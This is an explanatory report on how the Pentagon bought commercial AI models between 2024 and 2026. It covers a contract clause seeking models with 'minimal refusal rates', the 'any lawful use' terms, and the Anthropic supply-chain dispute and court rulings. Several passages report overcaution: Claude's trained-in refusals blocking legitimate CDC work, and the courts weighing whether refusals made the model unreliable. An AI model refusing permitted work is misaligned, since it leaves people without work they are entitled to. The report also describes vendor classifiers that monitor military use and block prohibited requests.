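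As one service directly relevant to prior testing, the companies were to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises," in which they would predict what might go wrong with their next models. The contracts' justification is that the labs know best what is coming, which is plausible because nobody else sees a model before its release. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that a company reporting on its own product has a conflict of interest. In her view, such forecasts have been light on evidence and tend to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The Pentagon could address part of that objection by testing the models itself, but it would still depend on the companies to warn it about features that do not yet exist.

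The scope of the work grew, and later versions listed new deliverables, which the government redacted. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated February 27, 2026, provided for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, and to help staff use the system. It also contains a fully redacted section called "System Oversight," which has no counterpart in the papers released for Google and xAI.

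The Trump administration agreed to Anthropic's usage restrictions when it signed the company's Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to an expert comment published by the University of Oxford (2026).

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

A contract can permit a use that the model refuses. For example, the public version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes.

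The Pentagon tried to have OpenAI remove much of this obstacle. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), one version of the agreement, labeled P00003, lists among OpenAI's deliverables the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models," defined as models that are built for national security and "have minimal refusal rates." The document does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing or how low a rate counts as minimal.

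It is disputed whether OpenAI accepted this language. OpenAI said it had rejected the clause in a draft and that the department then removed it. Both sides signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, that records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version P00003 but does not show which text that was. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released pages was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the page came from the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. The government promised to release the correct version but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI, a statement that does not cover earlier versions. The February 27 amendment has the same heading about mission models, but everything beneath it is blacked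 out.

The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed the clause, but they are poor evidence that OpenAI agreed. If the company's account is right, OpenAI removed a term that its military customer had asked for, which is a modest sign of vendor power. But a company can reduce refusals without promising to, by training a model for government users. OpenAI's denial covers the contract language, not how often the models it delivered refuse.

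### Changes to the buying rules, October 2024 to December 2025

While the companies were changing their policies, two administrations were revising the rules for buying from them. President Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), issued that October, gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 30 days to set up a working group on AI procurement. The group had until May 2025 to recommend changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Its proposals were to include objective measures of a system's safety, security and trustworthiness, and a quicker purchasing process that kept "appropriate checks to mitigate safety risks."

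Biden also ordered a framework for managing the risks of AI in national security. The risks he listed included operators who do not understand a system's limits and staff who rely too much on its output. Both concern human review, a term of delegation that the released contract text barely covers. By the working group's deadline, President Trump had taken office and issued his own procurement orders. In June 2026 he signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that the Council on Foreign Relations says revokes certain Biden-era restrictions.

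Trump's April 9, 2025 order on defense acquisition directed the Pentagon to consider commercial products first and to prefer other transaction agreements and other fast purchasing methods. Congress had required a preference for commercial products since 1994, a requirement Palantir invoked in court against the Army, but the general preference for other transaction agreements was new. That preference moved more purchases to contracts in which the parties have to negotiate almost every safeguard.

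A second order, six days later, began a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. It directed officials to remove any provision that was neither required by statute nor essential to sound procurement. The government published the new text in stages during 2025, and agencies started using it before the formal rulemaking. The administration called the rewrite the most significant reform in the regulation's 41 years. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argues that it increased the burden on individual deals. When a standard clause is removed, its protection remains only if a contracting officer remembers to ask for it and the vendor agrees.

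In November 2025 Hegseth reorganized the Pentagon's buying system. He put each group of related programs under one executive and told these executives to favor commercial products and quick delivery. That made one official answerable for delays in each group, which supporters of reform had long wanted. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the overhaul, reports that the Pentagon was at the same time sharply cutting department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. The center also doubts that the Pentagon can get enough data about proprietary systems to check them properly.

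Congress followed with the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. Before it passed, Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that the bill would cut back the data on production costs and the product testing that the Pentagon uses to check contractors' claims. The loss of cost data matters less for a chatbot than for a custom-built system, because sellers of commercial products had been exempt from certifying their costs since the 1990s, but the reduction in testing matters for both.

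These reforms were meant to speed up Pentagon buying, mostly of missiles, ships and drones, and none of them adopts an AI vendor's usage policy. But they made the vendor's product and standard terms the most likely starting point for AI contracts, and they left officials fewer ready-made clauses for changing those terms.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026, one of three coordinated memoranda that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reviewed for contractors. In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) set a goal of becoming an "AI-first" force and launched seven projects. One would develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." Another was GenAI.mil, an internal website that would give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial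 models.

**Models within 30 days of release.** Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were months or years old. He told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors that the latest models be deployable within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. A commander may presumably keep an older version, because the instruction only requires that the new one be available. Even so, the Pentagon has chosen to let vendors influence when its models change, because the military's deadline for checking a new model now depends on the vendor's release date. If a company releases a model every three months, testers have one month to examine it and two more before the next arrives.

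The under secretary for research and engineering was to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* likewise described a power to waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery. Hegseth's list of obstacles to AI includes "test and evaluation and certification," as well as rules on data sharing, contracting, hiring and authorizations to operate, the security approvals that software needs before it may run on a military network. The board cannot waive an act of Congress, so the Pentagon would still have to tell lawmakers about changes to its policy on autonomous weapons. But that policy, Directive 3000.09, is internal, as are the department's AI ethical principles. Read literally, the board's power extends to both, though Hegseth mentioned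 neither.

**"Any lawful use" within 180 days.** The under secretary for acquisition had until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the vendor's usage policy prohibits. Its effect depends on how much the law forbids. No U.S. statute limits how the military may use autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgment without defining how much is appropriate. In such areas, the clause replaces the vendor's limits with the department's own policy, which the department can rewrite.

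Hegseth added that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." This could refer only to contract terms, but Tillipman thinks it can reasonably be read to cover technical limits as well, including refusals. The draft clause on refusal rates fits her reading. In the same paragraph, Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to hit first. Those are judgments about the future and about priorities, and there is no set of correct answers to score them against.

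Two less noticed instructions work in opposite directions. Hegseth told program managers to insist on modular designs that let another company replace a component without the main contractor's help. If they succeed, the Pentagon could change models as it changed suppliers on Project Maven in 2018, and a vendor's refusal would cause it little trouble. He also ordered that future funding depend mainly on measures of how much staff use an AI system and how it affects missions. Because use is far easier to count than effect, a tool could win funding because it is popular, and the military would build its procedures around the products staff habitually use.

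The unclassified text contains no instruction on how carefully people should check a model's output before acting on it.

### The case for speed and the case against

Hegseth's main argument was that military AI is a race, so "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He gave no estimate of either risk. In a speech three days later he called slow data sharing, testing and contracting "operational risks," according to Air University. He had a sound reason to distrust vendors' limits, because SpaceX's reported shutdown over Kherson had shown that a supplier can cut off service during an operation. The best evidence for his argument is Ukraine's fast wartime approval of drones. But Ukraine accepted weaker checks as a wartime exception, with full testing to follow, whereas Hegseth applied a wartime standard to a department that was also buying office software.

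Tillipman argues that the strategy treats oversight as an obstacle to deployment. More broadly, she criticizes Hegseth for presenting speed and governance as a trade-off. Under that approach, testing, security approval and contract review are no longer the baseline for every purchase, because programs can ask to have them waived. Deciding when to waive them takes expertise, and the Pentagon's acquisition workforce was shrinking through retirements, buyouts and layoffs. She also points out that "any lawful use" terms move the responsibility for managing risk to the government. A vendor's ban on using its model to select targets is a crude safety measure, even if the department doesn't want it, and a department that removes the ban has to judge for itself when the model is too unreliable for the job.

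Her point about staff is harder for the department to answer. A waiver board might work well if its members could tell a pointless form from a necessary test, but the strategy gives them broad authority to waive requirements without enough means to judge which ones matter. Steckler (2026), a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, questions whether the trade-off exists at all. Steckler argues that trust will determine how widely troops use AI, and recommends that the Pentagon invest in testing environments and set clear minimum requirements. If that is right, a poorly tested model that reaches a headquarters within 30 days may sit unused. But this may be too hopeful, since people also rely on tools they have no good reason to trust.

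The lawful-use clause had effects before its deadline. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that OpenAI deliberated for months over whether its employees would accept ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, because the Pentagon wanted it for "all lawful uses." OpenAI announced in February that it would join.

### One model bought in three ways

Suppose an Army headquarters wants a commercial language model to summarize intelligence reports and rank possible targets. The vendor's usage policy permits the summaries but forbids the ranking, and the Army's lawyers consider both lawful. Whether the vendor's restriction applies depends partly on how the Army buys the model. The comparison below draws on Tillipman's article and on her explanation of the main purchasing routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*.

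| Question | Commercial product | Other transaction agreement | Through an integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can limit use? | The vendor, whose standard terms apply unless it agrees to change them | Whichever side negotiated the limit | The vendor through its license to the integrator; the integrator through its contract with the Army |
| Who can stop service? | The Army, at its convenience; the vendor must usually keep working during a dispute | Whoever has that right under the agreement | The Army can end the integrator's contract; the vendor may be able to end the license |
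| Where do disputes go? | The contracting officer, then a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims | The procedure in the agreement, if it has one | The Army and the integrator use their contract's procedure; the integrator and the vendor use theirs |

In a commercial purchase, the Army starts with the same terms as a bank or an airline. It can ask for the right to use the AI to rank targets, but the vendor has to agree and may want more money. If the Army accepts standard terms that forbid this use and an officer ranks targets anyway, the vendor can complain to the contracting officer, who works for the government, and then appeal under the Contract Disputes Act. This process usually ends in a payment and takes months or years, too long to stop a headquarters that needs its target list by evening. A vendor that cut off access in the meantime might itself break the contract.

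The regulations give neither side a starting advantage under an other transaction agreement. The Army can make target ranking a condition of the deal, and the vendor can insist on its ban. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply, so the two sides have to write their own dispute procedure, which might require senior executives and officials to meet before anyone suspends the service. Without a procedure, they may have to settle where to take a dispute about targets before they can resolve it. The flexibility that AI companies liked in these agreements therefore helps whichever side negotiates better and needs the deal less urgently.

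An integrator adds a second contract, between itself and the vendor, which the Army may never see. The integrator might promise the Army any lawful use while its license from the vendor still forbids target ranking. Both the vendor and the Army would then have to take their complaints to the integrator. The vendor may not even know which headquarters is using its model, much as Microsoft could not see what Unit 8200 stored on its servers. If the vendor ends the license, the integrator can connect a different model to the same screens. The officer would find a differently ranked list the next morning, although nobody in the Army had chosen the new model or tested it on the Army's reports.

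How a model is deployed can matter more than any of these contracts. A vendor that runs the model on its own cloud can, within hours, add a filter that blocks target ranking. If the model runs on a closed government network, the vendor may be unable to see how it is used, and only the limits trained into the model still apply. A promise of "any lawful use" does not make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. To get a model that complies, the Army needs a right to a different version, which is presumably why the Pentagon wanted refusal rates in OpenAI's contract.

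Many headquarters never face this choice, because they get AI as an upgrade to office software that the military already licenses. A unit that wants special terms for the AI feature would have to reopen the whole agreement, so the vendor's defaults usually stand. Offices that order from the government's central purchasing schedule also get terms that someone else negotiated. A traditional negotiated contract gives officials the most room to write their own rules on use, testing and audits, but they tend to avoid it for AI because the process is slow.

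Hegseth's clause reversed the default on all these routes, at least on paper. A vendor that wanted to keep a limit now had to persuade the Pentagon to make an exception to its standard language. Anthropic was the first to try. Its dispute involved two of the three routes. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions in an other transaction agreement signed in July 2025, and Claude models also reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System.

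## The dispute over usage limits, February to December 2026

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use of Claude but still barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. In response, the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. By the end of September 2026, one federal court had ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon.

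### From the first talks to the order to remove Claude

The dispute began over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for staff. When the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to the site in fall 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model "for all lawful uses," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft terms from December until March. Hegseth's January strategy required similar language in every AI contract.

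Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon bar a supplier from sensitive purchases. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

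The later dates below come from the same order and from *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public database of court cases.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| February 27, 3:47 p.m. | Trump orders all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out |
| February 27, about an hour later | Hegseth orders the supply chain designation and forbids military contractors any commercial activity with Anthropic |
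| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal determination, which Anthropic learns of the next day |
| March 5 | The Pentagon's chief information officer tells staff to remove Claude within 180 days |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and petitions the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| March 26 | The California court suspends both February 27 orders and one designation |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the other designation |
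| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon, 2-1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets any agency exclude risky information technology. Congress sent challenges under the 2018 law directly to the D.C. Circuit, so two courts heard the same dispute.

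### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations." He also wrote that the company wanted an approval role in operations. He later explained that, at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Finally, he cited an Anthropic executive's question to another software company about Claude's use in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

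The fear that a company could shut off its product during an operation applies more to Starlink, which SpaceX reportedly cut off over Kherson, than to Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic built for national security customers. Once Anthropic has delivered the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what staff ask it, according to evidence the government did not rebut. The Pentagon stopped relying on the shutdown argument. On March 17 Michael told the California court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to change or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions.

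The argument about new versions is more plausible. Anthropic updates Claude by training a complete replacement model rather than patching the old one. The government argued that the company could build its own moral and policy judgments into the replacement without telling anyone, whatever the contract said. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before approving it, but they can try only a sample of the requests that staff will make. However, any vendor could do the same as Anthropic, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models. It said the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

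The limits also created a practical problem that did not depend on sabotage. A commander planning an operation has to know what the tool is allowed to do, but phrases such as "mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" are open to interpretation. If a defensive system picks out incoming missiles and fires at them under an operator's supervision, the company and the command might disagree about whether that counts as autonomous warfare. A vendor that helps interpret a limit has some say over operations, though Hegseth's complaint about a corporate "veto" exaggerated what Anthropic could do to a deployed model.

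Anthropic based its limit on weapons mainly on reliability. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, a promise to obey the law did not satisfy the company because, Amodei argued, AI allows things that "existing law was not written to address." A model might, for example, combine records that an agency may lawfully hold separately into a detailed profile of one person.

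Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which answers the charge that Anthropic was holding the military hostage. The limits were already in force when the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and then the July 2025 agreement.

The weak point in Anthropic's position was enforcement. On Claude Gov, the two limits existed only in the contract. The company could not see or stop a violation, so the limits depended on the Pentagon's willingness to honor them. The best technical evidence against the Pentagon's fear of a shutdown was therefore also evidence of how little control the company had.

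### OpenAI's agreement and the word "intentionally"

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had its own deal with the Pentagon. Tillipman recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy." OpenAI published some of the agreement's language but not the full text, and did not say what kind of contract it was.

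OpenAI's published terms allow any lawful use and refer to existing rules on autonomous weapons, surveillance, intelligence oversight and the military's role in domestic law enforcement. They rule out a use if the law or Pentagon policy already forbids it, and the Pentagon makes the first judgment about what is forbidden. Anthropic had wanted a prohibition that did not depend on existing rules. For weapons, OpenAI's limit is much looser than Anthropic's. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, so one that passes the required reviews could comply with it.

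OpenAI says the agreement refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today." If that wording works as the company suggests, the Pentagon could not loosen OpenAI's limits just by rewriting the directive. Tillipman points out that outsiders cannot check how the wording works without the agreement's full text.

The deal provoked a user boycott, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. On March 2 Altman posted new language on X that opens with "consistent with applicable laws" and bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

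The word "intentionally" could exclude much surveillance of Americans from the ban. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map everyone in contact with a foreign arms dealer, and the map includes forty Americans. Because the analyst was investigating a foreigner, the Pentagon could say that it collected the Americans' details incidentally and had not intentionally used the system for domestic surveillance, even though it now holds a chart of their contacts. Tillipman argues that this exception could defeat the ban unless there is a definition of domestic surveillance that covers such foreseeable results, or a procedure for handling them. The opening phrase about applicable laws is also unclear, since it could either reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already prohibits.

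OpenAI defended the deal mainly on technical grounds. It said the Pentagon would reach its models only through the cloud, with OpenAI controlling access and monitoring. It said it could also run and update classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for prohibited uses, and that staff with security clearances would be involved. Unlike a contract clause, these controls, which OpenAI calls its "safety stack," could block a request before anyone acts on the answer.

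According to this description, OpenAI kept more power over a model in use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon therefore punished Anthropic over a risk of interference and, on the same day, accepted an arrangement with OpenAI that made interference technically easier. Most likely, officials objected more to a vendor's claim to decide which uses were acceptable than to its technical ability to stop one. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a shutdown during an operation, but it removes that risk only if OpenAI never uses its controls against the Pentagon's wishes.

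Altman's remarks suggest OpenAI would be reluctant to. He told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," and hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them." He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. The published terms do not specify what happens if a classifier blocks a lawful request. Hegseth's strategy called for models without usage constraints on lawful military work, so the Pentagon would probably argue that the classifier must not block such requests.

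### Regulation by contract and its limits

Tillipman argues more broadly that the United States has begun to make rules for military AI through individual contracts, which she calls "regulation by contract," and that contracts cannot replace public law. A contract binds only the parties who signed it, and they can amend it in private, while a statute binds everyone and changes only after a public vote. OpenAI's limits on surveillance changed within days because of public anger, without formal review, and the public learned of the new wording from an executive's social media account.

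She also argues that if the Pentagon uses a model in a way the vendor considers forbidden, the vendor can usually only complain afterwards. It can end the contract, but that withdraws the whole product and doesn't undo what has already happened. Even ending the contract may be impossible in wartime. She cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep it running until there was a replacement.

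The Constitution and surveillance statutes also restrict the government, whatever its contracts with vendors allow. Tillipman accepts this but objects that officials and companies are working out in private negotiations how those laws apply to AI. Software controls such as OpenAI's safety stack can block a forbidden use as it occurs, but only as long as the vendor keeps them in place and the Pentagon tolerates them.

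The administration makes a more serious argument against vendor-written limits. Voters elect the president, who appoints the officials in charge of the military, but they do not elect a company's chief executive. If a company's limits conflict with military policy, democratic accountability favors the military's policy. This is a good argument against relying on Anthropic's judgment, but it does not undermine Tillipman's position that Congress and the courts should decide. A defender of contracts could still argue that imperfect limits are better than none while Congress deliberates, but Anthropic's experience weakens that argument, since its limits lasted about two years and ended when the customer no longer wanted them.

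### The California ruling of August 27

The California case was about the penalties the Pentagon imposed in addition to choosing another vendor. Judge Rita Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice," and she did not decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

Lin found first that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had written in his memorandum that the company's risk had grown partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press," and Hegseth had attacked its "arrogance" and "rhetoric" in his post. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years, and its records contained no supply chain concern about the company before the dispute became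 public. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting without giving it notice or a chance to respond. She thought a hearing would have mattered because Michael's main fear was based on a misunderstanding that Anthropic could have corrected.

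The designation also failed under section 3252. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, secretly add a harmful function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but neither the government's records nor the six identical notices he sent to congressional committees contained any discussion of alternatives. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

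The government did not defend the most sweeping part of Hegseth's order, which told contractors to end all business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorized it. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Much of the technical evidence came from Anthropic's own employees, but the government offered nothing to contradict it and relied on some of it.

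### The D.C. Circuit ruling of September 25

The D.C. Circuit had hinted at its view in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It acknowledged that the petition raised "novel and difficult questions," but weighed what it saw as a contained financial loss for one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The majority emphasized restrictions trained into the model more than the contract. Anthropic acknowledges training Claude not to do certain things, and these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from completing tasks for government users. The majority also cited the dispute over whether the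 contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. It reasoned that these facts together left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

The wording of the 2018 law made this conclusion easier to reach. It covers the risk that "any person," not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design to deny or disrupt its use. A company that trains a model to refuse some requests could be said to manipulate the model's design and deny a use, even if it does so openly and with good intentions.

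| Question | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
| Whose conduct can create the risk? | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Did Anthropic's conduct qualify? | No; the law concerns covert sabotage | Yes; trained-in limits made Claude's performance uncertain |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
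| Was the process fair? | No; notice came too late | Yes; prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

The statutes explain why the two courts disagreed about what counts as a risk, but not why they disagreed about the First Amendment. On that question, they attributed different motives to the same officials based on the same events. The majority's summary understates the evidence of retaliation, because the public attacks came before the formal analysis. But Anthropic had argued for AI regulation for years without being punished, and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the term, which gives the majority's view some support.

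The evidence for the risk is also open to question. In the best-documented refusal, the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case shows how a civilian safeguard can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which has different safeguards.

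Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the law's definition of supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Clearinghouse writes that she argued Anthropic fit the definition, but that would support the majority, so its summary is probably missing the word "not".

Other critics objected to the breadth of the ruling. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the government more typically gives this label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words described different threats. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026), from the technology industry's trade group, warns of uncertainty for contractors.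 CCIA's members sell to the government and have an interest in a narrow reading, but the concern is reasonable because every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, and the ruling does not make clear which refusals could lead to a vendor's exclusion.

Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had offered the judges a narrower solution at the hearing in May. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), he said the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs. The Pentagon answered that declining to buy Claude directly would not remove it from contractors' products. This is a real gap in Dunbar's solution, because the department gets much of its software through integrators. However, Lin noted that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already have ways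 to exclude subcontractors.

Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed Lin's March preliminary order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

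For now, the two decisions allow contractors to do business with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work, and the president's government-wide ban has no effect on the agencies covered by Lin's ruling. The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own contracts and from the subcontracts that serve them.

### NSPM-11 and the update to Directive 3000.09

On June 5, while both cases were pending, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memo's rule on ending contracts is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

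The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract "or other means," that no company has the capability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the requirement covers capability, a vendor's promise not to interfere would not be enough if the vendor still could. Claude Gov, which Anthropic cannot access after delivery, comes closer to meeting this requirement than a cloud service whose maker can update its filters at any time. If agencies apply the memorandum literally, OpenAI would have to get approval for material changes to its classifiers or give up control of them.

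The rule is less clear about refusals that a company trains into a model before delivery. They prevent some uses, but the government may have known about them when it approved the model. The White House also requires systems to be "steerable," meaning someone can shape their internal behavior toward chosen objectives. An agency could cite that requirement to request a version with fewer refusals.

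Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes work they do as subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring expect officials to turn the memorandum's general principles into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). If they do, vendors will face these conditions when they bid, even without a supply chain designation.

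The Pentagon and intelligence agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to revise their buying processes so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) blamed the Biden administration for dangerous dependence on single vendors. Having several suppliers reduces the harm any one can do by withdrawing, as Unit 8200's move away from Microsoft suggested. It is also less drastic than blacklisting, but it works only if units can switch models without rebuilding the systems around them.

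The memorandum bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and holds commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. The Electronic Privacy Information Center dismissed such assurances as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The wording doesn't address Anthropic's objection, which was to surveillance that the law already allows.

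NSPM-11 also required the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The new version must respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's policies, including the ban on vendor control. The memorandum does not specify whether to keep the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" or the senior review. Crowell & Moring warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare.

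The deadline for a new version was September 3, 2026. As of early December, the public record shows no sign of one, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon is late or has finished one but not released it. Outsiders have only the 2023 text, which leaves the status of software that ranks targets uncertain. OpenAI's published limit on autonomous weapons depends on Pentagon policy of this kind.

### The clause beyond Anthropic, and Congress

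In May the Pentagon extended the "any lawful use" clause to eight vendors on its classified networks, making it the normal term without Anthropic's agreement. A company that wanted to keep its own limits would now be asking for something its competitors had given up.

Civilian agencies followed a similar path. In early 2026, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for much of the government, proposed a clause requiring vendors to allow any lawful government purpose. According to Tillipman, the draft would also have barred AI systems from refusing to produce output or analysis because of a vendor's "discretionary policies." It would therefore have covered how the model responds as well as how the government may use it. The disease agency's trouble with Claude is the best argument for such a rule, because public health staff may need to ask questions about dangerous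 pathogens that a commercial model refuses to answer. The drawback is that a model cannot always tell a public health researcher from someone misusing an official account. The General Services Administration later issued a final clause, which may not keep the draft's wording on refusals.

Congress has had less influence on the outcome than the presidency or the courts. It wrote the supply chain laws that Hegseth used, but it wrote the older one with counterfeit parts and malicious code in mind. It could require the Pentagon to explain the designation, but the notices Congress received left out the required discussion of alternatives.

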